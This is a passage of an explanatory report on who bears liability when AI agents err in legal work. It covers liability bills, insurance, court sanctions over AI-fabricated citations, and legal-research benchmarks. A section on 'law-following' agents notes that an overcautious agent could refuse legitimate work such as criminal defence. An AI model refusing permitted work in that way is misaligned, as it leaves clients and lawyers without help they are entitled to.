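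Courts have since become more willing to apply product liability to AI. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the company behind a chatbot app after her teenage son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app, not the ideas or expression in its conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial.

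That distinction would be hard to apply to a legal agent that both explains a statute and calculates the deadline. A fault in the code that counts days looks like a design defect, while a wrong explanation of the statute looks more like expression. *Garcia* also concerned a death, so the judge did not have to decide whether product liability covers purely financial loss. It ordinarily doesn't, so a client who persuaded a court that the agent was a product could still lose.

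### Bills to expand or limit developers' liability

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced on 29 September 2025, would remove most of these obstacles. It would classify AI systems as products, and the text published by the U.S. Congress defines harm to include "financial or reputational injury". According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*, the bill would also make contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limit liability under the act or under state law on harm from AI.

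A client would still have to prove that the agent was defective or that the developer was careless, broke an express promise, or failed to give adequate warnings. One wrong date might not be enough, since even a well-designed agent can make an occasional mistake.

The bill would treat a "deployer", which could include a law firm, as a developer if it substantially modified or intentionally misused the system. Firms would want to know whether rewriting an agent's instructions counts as a substantial modification. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that other deployers could ask a court to dismiss a claim against them if the developer is available and solvent. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that the bill would override state law only where the two conflict, so a client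 could probably still sue the lawyer for malpractice.

U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed nearly the opposite in the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (RISE Act). According to PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025*, the bill would shield certain developers from civil liability for AI errors when licensed professionals use their systems to serve clients. To qualify, developers would have to publish information about their models. In a statement quoted by PYMNTS, Lummis argued that professionals are "ultimately responsible for the advice and decisions they make".

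Neither bill has become law. At the end of August 2026, PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed that bill as introduced, and AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* lists no co-sponsors and no action after introduction. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes them first.

Illinois legislators have introduced two bills with rules on developers and deployers similar to those in the AI LEAD Act. The last action listed for one of them, the *AI Product Liability Act*, is its referral on 18 February 2026 to a state Senate panel on AI and social media.

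### Who pays for a $200,000 loss

Suppose an AI agent enters a wrong deadline and a client loses a claim worth $200,000. The lawyer carelessly failed to check the date, so the firm is liable for the full amount. The firm pays the vendor $12,000 a year, and their contract caps the vendor's liability at a year's fees. The firm's malpractice insurance has a $10,000 deductible, the part of a loss that the firm must pay itself.

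The table shows what happens if the agent's error breached the vendor's contract, no other exclusion applies and, where there is no cap, a court holds the vendor responsible for half the loss. If the insurer has paid, any money from the vendor goes to the insurer first.

| Situation | Vendor pays | Insurer pays | Firm pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap, firm insured | $12,000 | $178,000 | $10,000 |
| No cap, firm insured | $100,000 | $90,000 | $10,000 |
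| Cap, policy excludes the agent's work | $12,000 | $0 | $188,000 |
| No cap, policy excludes the agent's work | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |

The cap makes no immediate difference to an insured firm. It moves $88,000 of the cost from the vendor to the malpractice insurer, which may recover it by charging lawyers higher premiums. The cap also does not affect the client, as long as somebody pays the firm's share.

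If the policy excludes the agent's work and the firm has only $50,000, the client could receive at most $62,000 with the cap, even if all the vendor's money reached them. Without the cap, the client could receive $150,000.

If an agent makes a mistake even though the lawyer was careful, there may be no human wrongdoer, and the firm may owe the client nothing. In that case the firm has no loss to pass on, and the cap is irrelevant. The client would have to sue the vendor directly, and the economic loss rule would probably defeat that claim.

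Malpractice policies generally cover negligent legal services, and a lawyer who fails to check an agent's work has usually been negligent in the ordinary way. But the policies often exclude fines and sanctions, and insurers can add conditions for AI. Besides the exclusions for highly autonomous uses, ACEDS reports that some insurers have warned that relying on AI without verifying its work could affect cover. It describes firms that tell their insurers about their agents early, ask what the policy covers, and keep records of how they supervise the work.

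If a firm's insurance policy requires human checking, the insurer might expect a lawyer to read every document, even if the firm bought the agent to avoid doing so and regulators accept its sampling procedure. Firms need to agree with their insurers on how much checking is required before they give the agent any work, because an insurer can also contest a policy if the firm misdescribed its use of AI when applying.

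### Making the AI system itself liable

Loy goes further and argues that the software itself should be liable, but only when it practises law without a lawyer's supervision. A lawyer who supervises the software would still be responsible for its work. Loy's main example of an unsupervised program is DoNotPay, a consumer app that helped people contest parking tickets and bring small claims. Its terms at the time required users to cover the company's losses from their use of the service.

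Loy proposes two ways to bring software before a court. The first borrows from maritime law, which lets an injured person sue a ship itself and claim against its value. Software has no comparable value to seize, so Loy suggests a claim on the revenue it earns. The second would give programs a limited legal personality, perhaps by requiring them to register with the government before they advise anyone.

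A registered program would still need money to pay claims. Loy would have bar associations require it to carry malpractice insurance, much as Oregon requires its lawyers to buy coverage from a state bar fund. The policy limit would have to be high, since one program can serve thousands of people at once. A policy with a total limit of $1 million would cover five losses of $200,000, and a single faulty update could cause losses above that limit in a day.

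Someone other than the agent, most likely the vendor, would have to pay the premiums. Legislators could get the same money to injured clients without creating a new kind of legal person by requiring the vendor to insure its product. Separate legal personality might even help vendors avoid liability, because a company could buy a small policy for a risky agent and argue that injured clients should seek compensation only from the agent.

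Loy's proposal would fill a gap where no lawyer is involved and no company is liable. It would do little for a law firm's client, who can already sue the firm.

### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

Some scholars would rather prevent harm through design than allocate its cost afterwards. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes that AI agents in high-stakes settings, such as government, should refuse to break important laws even when their principals tell them to. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) includes that article among the 21 peer-reviewed works it reviews.

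O'Keefe and colleagues compare such an agent with a human one, who must be loyal to a principal only within the limits of the law. They think the approach is now practical because AI models can read and reason about ordinary legal texts, so programmers don't have to translate each rule into code. They also want the law to impose duties directly on AI agents.

In a law firm, a law-following agent might refuse to backdate a witness's signature or destroy documents that the other side had requested. Such refusals would restore one of the protections a firm loses when it replaces a paralegal with software. The vendor's responsibility would also be clearer, because a vendor that sold an agent as law-following could be liable if the agent readily forged documents.

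Refusal is harder to design for legal work than for most other work. Lawyers may properly argue that a court should change the law, defend people who have committed crimes, and keep secrets that the police want. An overcautious agent could refuse to help with any of these. Many of the relevant duties also depend on facts the agent may not have, such as whether a witness signed on Tuesday.

Designing agents to follow the law would not prevent honest mistakes either. An agent that enters 1 May instead of 1 March is not obeying an unlawful order. But if the law also gave agents a duty of care, entering the wrong date could breach it, and legislators could make the firm or the vendor pay for the breach.

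### The case for leaving liability with the lawyer

Opponents of shared liability point out that the lawyer decides how to use and check the agent and knows what is at stake in each case. A vendor can't tell whether a calendar date belongs to a claim worth $2,000 or one worth $2 million, but a lawyer can, and can check the date for the larger claim twice.

Courts have long expected this of lawyers who use ordinary software. Loy discusses *Symbionics v. Ortlieb* (2011), in which a lawyer missed an appeal deadline after an electronic calendar reverted to the wrong year. The federal appeals court refused to excuse what it called "total dependence on a computer application" that the lawyer did not fully understand.

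Lawyers can also insure against mistakes and spread the premiums across their clients. A vendor that charges $12,000 a year cannot take on many $200,000 losses without raising its prices. Clio's contract states that its prices reflect the limits on its liability. Higher prices could put useful products out of reach for small firms and their clients. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) warns more broadly that the AI LEAD Act and another Hawley bill would set back American AI and the economy.

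Sharing liability could also leave clients to work out who was at fault, which they don't have to do when one lawyer is responsible. This is a good reason not to make the client divide the claim, but it does not justify the caps. The law could let the client recover everything from the lawyer, and then let the lawyer recover a fair share from the vendor. The client would still have one person to hold responsible, and the vendor would have more reason to fix its product. Firms could achieve part of this without waiting for Congress by negotiating higher caps.

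That arrangement would not help a client whose lawyer was careful or has no money. Those clients need a direct claim against the vendor, which will probably require legislation if the loss is purely financial.

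## What courts have done when AI-assisted work was wrong

A judge who finds a false citation in a brief doesn't need to decide what the AI vendor owes, because the lawyer who signed the brief is already before the court. The judge may still have to divide the blame among several people who worked on the brief.

The lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin maintains a database of cases in which a court or tribunal has commented on AI-generated errors in legal filings. By May 2026 it held more than 1,300 cases from around the world, according to Fortune (2026). UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* counted more than 225 in American federal courts in the first three months of 2026.

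Charlotin's list includes people who represented themselves, so lawyers account for only part of the total, though Fortune writes as though every case involved a paying client. The total is also too low. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Hallucination Stemming from Contract Lawyer's Research* (2025) notes that judges don't mention every false citation, and that most American rulings come from state trial courts and never reach Westlaw, a leading legal database.

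The first famous case was *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). One New York lawyer did his research with ChatGPT, a colleague signed the result without checking it, and the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. At the time, lawyers could say with some plausibility that they hadn't known a chatbot could invent a case. By 2026 that excuse was no longer plausible, and more of the lawyers who got into trouble had some procedure for checking AI work. In the harder cases, courts have to decide whether that procedure was good enough.

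### A paralegal as the only check

The California Court of Appeal decided *Del Biaggio v. Bansen* on 10 July 2026. The case bears directly on the supervision model because the lawyer had left the checking to a paralegal. Reason published long extracts from the decision.

The lawyer, Floyd, finished an appeal brief for his client, Del Biaggio, during a trial in another case. During breaks in the trial he used generative AI to add quotations from past cases, and he asked his paralegal to verify them. She had already verified every source in an earlier draft. After what she described as "a brief exchange", she believed that Floyd had verified the additions himself. Nobody had, and the brief reached the court with invented quotations on important points, including one attributed to the California Supreme Court.

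Floyd blamed a "communication error" and said that his office used AI in line with the State Bar's guidance. The court replied that his plan "would have been inappropriate even if it had not gone awry". The guidance requires a lawyer to review AI output before filing it, and Floyd had never intended for himself or another lawyer to read the new case law.

The judges also relied on *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), in which the Court of Appeal said that lawyers have a fundamental duty to read the authorities they cite and determine that those authorities support the argument. In *Noland*, nearly all the quotations in a lawyer's opening brief were fabricated. McGuireWoods' *California Appellate Court Issues $10K Sanctions in State's First Published Opinion* (2025) reports that the court fined the lawyer $10,000 and ordered that its opinion be served on the client.

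Floyd was away at trial, but the court thought this made it even less appropriate to expect a paralegal to take responsibility for what he had written about cases he apparently hadn't seen. It also thought the quotations should have made him suspicious, because they stated exactly the proposition he needed and he had found nothing like them when he researched the same issue for the trial court. A paralegal comparing quotations with their sources would have had no reason to know that, and only someone who had done the earlier research could see that the new authorities were too good to be true. This is probably the best practical argument for making the lawyer check them.

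Floyd then waited more than three months to withdraw the quotations after realising that nobody had verified them. He withdrew them a few days before oral argument. In his favour, he had admitted using AI and had eventually corrected the record. The court ordered him to pay it $1,500. He also had to report the matter to the State Bar, according to California Attorney's Fees' *Appeal Sanctions, Paralegal Time, Reasonableness Of Fees*. The court awarded no sanctions money to the opposing side, which had found some of the errors, and did not penalise the paralegal.

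### Delegating the draft and the check

In an ordinary law office, a lawyer who has read ten cases and written an argument from them can sensibly ask a paralegal to confirm the quotations and page numbers. Under Floyd's plan, software would have supplied the law and a paralegal would have confirmed it, so no lawyer would have opened the cases. The court in *Del Biaggio* objected to delegating drafting to AI and citation checks to paralegals with no lawyer's review in between, but it didn't forbid either practice on its own.

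In the same decision, the court held that a contract entitling the winner of a lawsuit to "attorney fees" also covered paralegals' time. One reason, according to California Courts Newsroom's *Promise to Pay Attorney Fees Includes Paralegal Expenses* (2026), was that excluding that time would encourage firms to run up higher bills.

It is less clear which lawyer must do the reading. The court criticised Floyd for not planning to have "any other lawyer" review the additions, which suggests that a colleague's review might have been acceptable. But it also said that he had to review personally the principal authority for his argument. On a cautious interpretation, another lawyer may check the minor citations, but the lawyer making the argument must read the important cases.

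Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate disputes, was stricter in a case with similar facts. Richard Rollo, a partner at Richards, Layton & Finger, used an AI search tool to help draft and condense a brief. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that he chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of the tool, which the firm had not approved for general use. He left the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and the brief he filed contained fabricated quotations and invented statements of law.

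In July 2026 Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026), in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, ordered Rollo and his firm to explain why she should not sanction them. She wrote that lawyers can't delegate the duties of candour and reasonable inquiry, and can't meet them "by relying on a paralegal, much less on an artificial intelligence program". In November she fined Rollo $2,500, although a junior lawyer had been involved. According to InternetUA's *Навчав колег користуватися ШІ, а сам не перевірив його цитати* (2026), a Ukrainian report of the final ruling, she held that a lawyer can't shift responsibility for a filing's accuracy onto junior colleagues either.

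A Massachusetts lawyer had given a similar explanation two years earlier. In *Smith v. Farwell* (2024), he attributed the fictitious cases in his filings to an associate and two recent law graduates who had not yet passed the bar exam. The judge accepted that he was contrite but still ordered him to pay $2,000, according to ABA Journal's *Lack of oversight may be why younger lawyers use fake AI citations*.

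Even a lawyer who checks the work personally can miss part of what needs checking. In a New York case that The Volokh Conspiracy's *Reminder* (2025) describes, lead counsel looked up every case in a legal database and confirmed it was real and relevant. But nobody compared the quotations with the opinions word for word, and the judge ordered the lawyers to explain themselves.

Senior Judge Stephen Glickman of the District of Columbia Court of Appeals gave paralegals a more definite role when he wrote separately in *Douglas v. Deutsche Bank*, a September 2026 case about a brief that cited four nonexistent authorities. ComplexDiscovery's *D.C.'s highest court struck a brief over four fake citations* reports his view that the main drafter should generally check the citations, and that "a trained paralegal" can then vet them at low cost. He thought third and fourth checks by other lawyers would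 waste money. His view is consistent with *Del Biaggio*, because in both a lawyer has read the cases before anyone relies on the paralegal's check.

*Del Biaggio* is a published appellate decision, so California's trial courts must follow it, but it is only persuasive elsewhere. The court examined Floyd's plan only because the plan had failed. If the paralegal had caught every invented quotation, no judge would have asked how the office worked.

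### When several lawyers work on a brief

Blame is harder to divide when two or more lawyers, or two firms, contributed to a filing. Judges have reached quite different results.

| Case | Who used the AI | Whom the court penalised | Whom the court spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Johnson v. Dunn* (Alabama, 2025) | A lawyer adding citations to a colleague's draft | That lawyer and two colleagues | Their firm |
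| *Lacey v. State Farm* (California, 2025) | A lawyer at one of two firms | Both firms | The individual lawyers |
| *Leiske v. Kidd* (Delaware, 2026) | The partner who signed | That partner | The firm |

In *Johnson*, a lawyer defending a former head of Alabama's prisons added citations from ChatGPT to draft motions without verifying them. Neither the colleague who had written the drafts nor the head of their practice group, whose name was on the motions, checked the additions. The federal judge publicly reprimanded all three, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. Will's order in *Leiske* quotes the *Johnson* judge's description of the conduct as "recklessness in the extreme". The judge did not penalize the firm, because it had taken reasonable steps to prevent such misconduct.

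In *Lacey*, a lawyer at one firm used AI to prepare an outline and sent it to lawyers at another, who put its research into a brief without knowing that AI had produced it. Nobody at either firm checked the citations. A special master, appointed to handle part of the case, ordered the two firms to pay $31,100 towards the other side's costs. He did not penalise any individual, partly because the lawyer who had used AI was candid about it. It makes some sense to make firms pay when everyone has assumed that somebody else did the checking, because the firms allowed that assumption.

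Local counsel are lawyers licensed in the place where a case is heard, and they often file papers that out-of-state lawyers have written. In November 2026 a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had violated conduct rules over AI-generated authorities in a brief, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third, who was local counsel, said he had received the filing at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its errors.

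A lawyer can be responsible for a filing and still pay nothing. In January 2026, a federal judge in Pennsylvania drew a similar distinction between two lawyers who had filed at least eight invented citations. Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026) reports that the judge ordered one to pay $4,000 to a nonprofit legal service and the other to share his firm's new AI policy with a Philadelphia lawyers' group as a lesson to others.

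Courts can also demand an explanation from every lawyer named on a filing. In *Lexos v. Overstock*, a patent case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas ordered each of the five lawyers in the signature blocks to explain why they should not face sanctions. It fined four of them a total of $12,000, according to Mealey's *Judge Hits Lawyers With $12,000 In Sanctions For AI Errors* (2026).

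A lawyer who only signed a faulty filing can face further consequences after the fine. In 2025, a federal judge in Wyoming found that a lawyer named Morgan, his associate and their local counsel had violated Rule 11 by filing motions that cited nine cases, eight of them invented. When Morgan later asked to appear in a Massachusetts lawsuit, the court in *Glenn Wilder and others v. President & Fellows of Harvard College* refused. One of its reasons was that he had let the motions be filed under his signature without reviewing them.

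The judges in *Douglas* disagreed about the responsibility of lawyers who only signed the brief. The panel wrote that "every firm attorney who signed the brief bears some responsibility". Glickman accepted that principle but did not think it required each signer to check every citation. He gave the example of government briefs in criminal appeals, which list the district's chief federal prosecutor alongside the trial prosecutors, though nobody expects the chief prosecutor to look up the cases. Glickman would hold the drafter responsible for the citations and supervisors responsible for neglecting training or oversight, which is close to how Rule 5.3 divides duties.

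### When the firm pays

Delaware's version of Rule 11, like the federal one, normally makes the firm jointly responsible. Will therefore required Rollo's firm to produce its AI policies and explain how it had communicated them and what safeguards it had. The firm could show that more than 200 people had taken its training by January 2026 and that its rules called for an experienced lawyer to check AI output. According to InternetUA, she concluded that the firm had done enough.

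The firm in *Douglas* also said it had a policy, which barred employees from drafting legal documents with AI. But it never gave the court a copy or said what the two other lawyers listed on the brief had done to review it. The lawyer who wrote the brief had used Google's AI search tool and told the court that this was her first appellate brief. The court struck the brief and referred the matter to disciplinary counsel.

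Some firms have paid far more than the individual lawyers. UIC Law Library describes a Cook County, Illinois, case over a brief for the Chicago Housing Authority that misrepresented the law fourteen times. The court ordered one lawyer to pay $10,000 and the firm to pay $49,500. In a bankruptcy case, a firm with more than 1,600 lawyers agreed to cover a lender's legal fees after a filing contained fabricated citations. The fees exceeded $50,000, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *One of the 100 Biggest American Law Firms Pays >$50K* (2025).

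Most of the firms that escaped a penalty did so because they had training and written rules in place before the mistake. Courts were therefore judging these firms by fault, even though Rule 11 starts from joint responsibility. Good training would not protect the same firm from vicarious liability to a client.

### Why some lawyers pay nothing and others lose the case

Judges give great weight to what lawyers do after someone finds the error. In *Lacey*, candour helped to spare the lawyer who had used AI. But in August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware still held a hearing on whether to sanction a lawyer who had himself disclosed multiple AI errors in a joint brief. Will thought Rollo's response had made matters worse. The day after his opponents complained, Rollo filed a "corrected" brief in which he deleted the quotation marks around invented passages but kept the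 false statements of law. He then accused the other side of seeking an advantage.

A lawyer who refuses to explain false citations can also be sanctioned. In July 2026 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, asked a lawyer where his nonexistent citations had come from. He would say only that they "did not come from a verified review of the cited opinions". The judges suspected AI but did not need to prove it. They awarded legal fees to the other side and referred him to a conduct committee, according to Human Resources Director's *Lawyer's fake citations draw sanctions in retaliation appeal* (2026). A California appeals court had likewise held in December 2025 that the lawyer who signs a brief is responsible for its inaccuracies whether or not AI caused them. It ordered the lawyer to pay $7,500, Bloomberg Law's *LA Lawyer Sanctioned After Opposing Counsel Claims AI Misuse* (2025) reports.

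These cases have done little to settle whether an AI agent is more like an assistant, a vendor's service or a tool, because a judge doesn't have to decide that if the signature is enough to hold the signer responsible.

The most severe penalties go well beyond a fine:

- In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over an Oregon winery, two lawyers faced penalties of $110,000, which Fortune calls the largest in American history for AI errors, and the court dismissed the case. Fortune counts 23 fabricated citations, while NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) counts 15, spread over three briefs. When the errors came to light, the lawyers offered no explanation.
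- In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, both sides filed AI-invented citations. A federal judge in Mississippi removed all four lawyers in June 2026 and barred the two from out of state from practising in that court for two years, according to Steptoe, a law firm. The same month, the Ninth Circuit suspended two immigration lawyers.
- A federal judge in New York imposed "case-terminating" sanctions, which end the case against the side at fault. The judge later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations, as Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports.

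The size of a financial sanction is a poor guide to how seriously a judge views the misconduct. A federal judge in Ohio called two lawyers' violations the "most egregious" he had ever seen, held them in contempt and referred them for discipline, but the financial sanction was $7,500, according to Mealey's report *Judge Says AI Conduct Led To 'Most Egregious' Rule Violations Ever Seen* (2026).

### What happens to the client

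Some of these penalties hurt innocent clients. Glickman observed that striking the brief in *Douglas* punished the client for its lawyer's offence. Duane Morris' *AI Hallucinated Case Citations Prompt Sanctions And Delay Class Action Settlement* (2026) describes another case, in which a lawyer seeking to represent a class of plaintiffs paid only $250 for his fabricated authorities. But the judge also found him inadequate to represent the class, which delayed its settlement.

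Courts sometimes make clients pay as well as their lawyers. In a Mississippi lawsuit against a university medical centre, the judge ordered the plaintiff to pay $1,000 and his former lawyer to pay $4,000, according to Frank Unstructured (2025), a blog that collects such rulings. American Inns of Court's *Ethical Pitfalls in the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* discusses the *Ader* case, in which the defendants and their lawyers both had to compensate the plaintiff for the costs of dealing with fake quotations.

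A client who wants the money back must bring a malpractice claim. A sanctions order may help the client prove carelessness, but not causation. Causation would be hard to prove in *Noland* because the Court of Appeal ruled against the client on settled law and considered the appeal unremarkable apart from the fabrications. Genuine citations would probably not have changed the result. The employee in the Eleventh Circuit case lost because he could not connect his dismissal to his complaint of discrimination, a failure that was also unrelated to the false citations.

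The winery plaintiffs and the losing client in New York have stronger malpractice claims because their lawyers' conduct cost them the case, but they would still have to prove that the original case was worth something. It's impossible to tell from sanctions rulings how often clients succeed in such claims, because lawyers and their insurers often settle them privately. The rising losses that Snape found among malpractice underwriters may mean that some clients are recovering money.

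These cases also over-represent invented citations, because an opponent or a judge's clerk can discover in a minute that a cited case does not exist. Glickman thought that real cases cited for something they don't support might be more dangerous, because they often come to light only when someone reads them closely. Errors in a contract, a letter of advice or an intake call may never come before a judge.

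All these rulings concern text that lawyers submitted to a court, and none deals with an agent that filed a document, sent an email or entered a deadline by itself. Rule 11 would not cover an unsigned email or calendar entry, so anyone harmed by one would have to rely on malpractice law. A caller misled by an intake agent might first have to prove that they had become a client.

If an agent calculated a deadline and a paralegal confirmed it, *Del Biaggio* and *Pincay* would support different outcomes. Under *Del Biaggio*, a lawyer may not leave both drafting and checking legal authority to others. In *Pincay*, the Ninth Circuit accepted that lawyers may leave calendars to trained paralegals and excused the resulting mistake. A judge could reconcile the two by treating the calculation of a routine date as clerical work and the reading of a case as legal judgment. That distinction would fail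 when the date depends on how a court has interpreted a statute, and a lawyer might not know that it does until someone has read the cases.

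## Whether a lawyer can check enough of an agent's work

A judge who penalises a lawyer for an unread citation assumes that the lawyer could have read it. That assumption is fair for a brief with twenty citations, but an AI agent can take hundreds of steps in an afternoon. If the lawyer can find the agent's errors with a reasonable amount of work, the threat of liability will lead to more checking and fewer harmed clients. Otherwise, liability will still compensate some clients but do little to prevent the errors.

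### How often agents get legal work wrong

The best-known hallucination rate comes from *Hallucination-Free* (2025), a Stanford study of commercial research tools from 2024. It found that the tools hallucinated on 17 to 33% of queries, meaning that they stated something false or cited a source that did not support the answer. The tools answered one question at a time, and the models behind them are long out of date.

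*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that carry out the whole research task. Fifteen practising lawyers wrote and reviewed 413 questions about American law, each with a list of points that a correct answer must contain. Thirteen models searched the web and a database of court opinions for up to three hours per question. An answer passed only if it made every required point and its citations were valid. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, passed on 42.9% of questions, although it earned 85.4% of the available marks.

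An answer could fail such a strict standard over a trivial omission, but across all the models, 29.5% of answers missed at least one of the most important points, such as the central legal conclusion. Another AI model graded the answers, after a trial in which it agreed with a panel of lawyers about as often as the lawyers agreed with one another.

Scores have risen since then. On 5 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led the live leaderboard for *Legal Research Bench* (2026) with 55.77%, apparently on a subset of 208 questions. Vals AI, which built the benchmark, describes the tasks as research that junior associates and paralegals routinely do.

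Firms also delegate longer jobs that end in a finished document. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* covers 120 private tasks from 24 practice areas. In a similar public task, the agent reviews a company's contracts before a merger and writes a report for the deal team. The leading agent, OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2, met 94.4% of the criteria but received credit for 20.8% of the tasks. An agent received no credit for a task if it missed a single criterion or made a seriously misleading statement.

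The gap between those two scores comes from the length of the tasks. *Parthenon Law* (2026) reports that the median matter in the public version of the benchmark has 57 criteria. An agent with an independent 94.4% chance of meeting each criterion would meet all 57 less than 4% of the time. If the private tasks are about as long, the actual score of 20.8% suggests that errors are concentrated in some of the tasks.

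The agents differ much more in how often they make things up than in how many of the criteria they meet. Astra for Law averaged 0.03 material hallucinations per task, or about one in every 33 tasks. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met slightly more of the criteria, 96.0%, but averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task. A firm that chose between these two by criteria met alone would pick Muse Spark, and its lawyers would have far more hallucinations to catch.

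Omissions are harder to check than false statements. A lawyer can test a citation by opening the case, but the answer doesn't show which cases the agent missed, so the lawyer can find them only by repeating some of the research. Long answers also take longer to check, and the lawyers' model answers in *Legal Research Bench* averaged 536 words, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about 2,320.

Even invented citations have not become steadily rarer. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave eight successive ChatGPT models the same 92 drafting prompts and looked up more than 8,000 citations. The share that was invented or mismatched fell from around 25% in the earliest models to 1.23% in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to verify.

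### How well people catch the errors

A reviewer can miss an error even when assigned to check for it. In March 2026, lawyers suing Amazon over supplement labels explained to a federal judge in Seattle how a false citation had got into their brief. *Anatomy Of A Citation Hallucination* (Riley, 2026) reports that an AI tool introduced the citation while "harmonizing" drafts, and that a fifth-year associate assigned to check the citations missed it.

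The clearest experiment on whether reviewers catch an AI's mistakes comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was correct to 19.8% when it was wrong, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

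These numbers don't transfer directly to a law office. The researchers made up the suggestions, and few firms would keep an agent that was wrong 30% of the time. A lawyer can also check an answer against its source, while a radiologist has to rely on judgment. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another medical review, reports that people defer to software more as its answers become harder to verify. That is a problem for legal research because agents do worst on questions whose answers are hard to verify. In *Legal Research Bench*, they passed 20.4% of the questions that required them to reconcile several authorities, compared with 29.9% of the others.

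Experiments with law students are more encouraging when the software makes checking easy. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) had 66 students review debt cases in which the defendant had not responded. An AI assistant recommended whether each legal requirement was met and highlighted the supporting passages in the court file. Students who used it were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster than those who did not. An earlier experiment with 206 law students, *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024), found that AI highlighting cut task time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone did not help.

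Those results show that people can work better with AI than without it, but not that they catch most of its errors. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a trial with about 100 students, all of whom used AI to revise a legal memo at the end. Weak drafts often improved, but some strong ones got worse, so some students must have accepted changes they should have rejected.

Time pressure makes human review much less effective, with or without AI. Lawyers at the Los Angeles court are supposed to verify more than a dozen requirements for each default judgment request, but they spend an average of four minutes on each one. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment, and 32% had errors that the creditor should have corrected first. The audit took research assistants about 14 minutes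 per case. A firm that gives its lawyers four minutes to review an agent's work should expect similar results, however careful the lawyers are.

### What a random sample can prove

If an agent takes 600 steps to prepare a case and each step has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, the agent makes three errors on average. The 0.5% rate is probably generous to the agent, since the best agent in Artificial Analysis' test missed 5.6% of the criteria, although criteria and steps are not the same thing.

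If an agent makes three errors in 600 steps, a lawyer who checks a random 60 of the steps (10%) will cover 0.3 errors on average. A lawyer who notices 90% of the errors in the steps checked will catch 0.27 of them, leaving about 2.7. To catch half of the three errors on average, the lawyer would have to check 56% of the steps.

The lawyer may also draw the wrong conclusion from the check. If the errors are independent, about 95% of such jobs contain at least one, but the lawyer's check finds nothing about 76% of the time. Most flawed jobs therefore pass the check, so a clean result is a poor reason for confidence.

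Testing an agent before using it, as Formal Opinion 512 allows for contract summaries, has a similar limit. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen items are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a true rate of 3%, a lawyer who tested 100 items would find no errors about 5% of the time. At the usual 95% confidence level, a test of 100 items that finds no errors therefore rules out only rates above roughly 3%. An agent with a 3% error rate would make 18 errors, on average, in 600 steps.

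The lawyer would need to check about 600 items and find no errors to show with the same confidence that the error rate is no higher than 0.5%. That is as many items as there are steps in the whole job. Such a test can be worthwhile for a firm that will use the agent on thousands of similar documents, but it makes little sense for a single case. The calculation holds only if the tester notices every error and the new work resembles the test.

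### Why lawyers should check the riskiest steps

A lawyer can do much better with the same 60 checks by using them on the steps where an error would cost the most. Suppose 60 of the agent's 600 steps involve court deadlines, messages to the other side or similar matters, and an error in one of them costs $50,000 on average. An error in any of the other 540 costs $500. The error rate is still 0.5% for both groups, and the lawyer still notices 90% of the errors in the steps they check.

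| What the lawyer checks | Steps checked | Errors left, on average | Expected cost of those errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 3.0 | $16,350 |
| A random 10% | 60 | 2.7 | $14,880 |
| The 60 riskiest steps | 60 | 2.7 | $2,850 |
| Everything | 600 | 0.3 | $1,635 |

Checking the 60 riskiest steps misses as many errors as checking 60 at random, but most of the missed errors would cause only small losses. If each check takes two minutes of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour, those 60 checks cost $600 and checking every step costs $6,000. Spending the extra $5,400 would reduce expected losses by only another $1,215. On these numbers, a sensible lawyer would check the riskiest steps and leave most of the rest.

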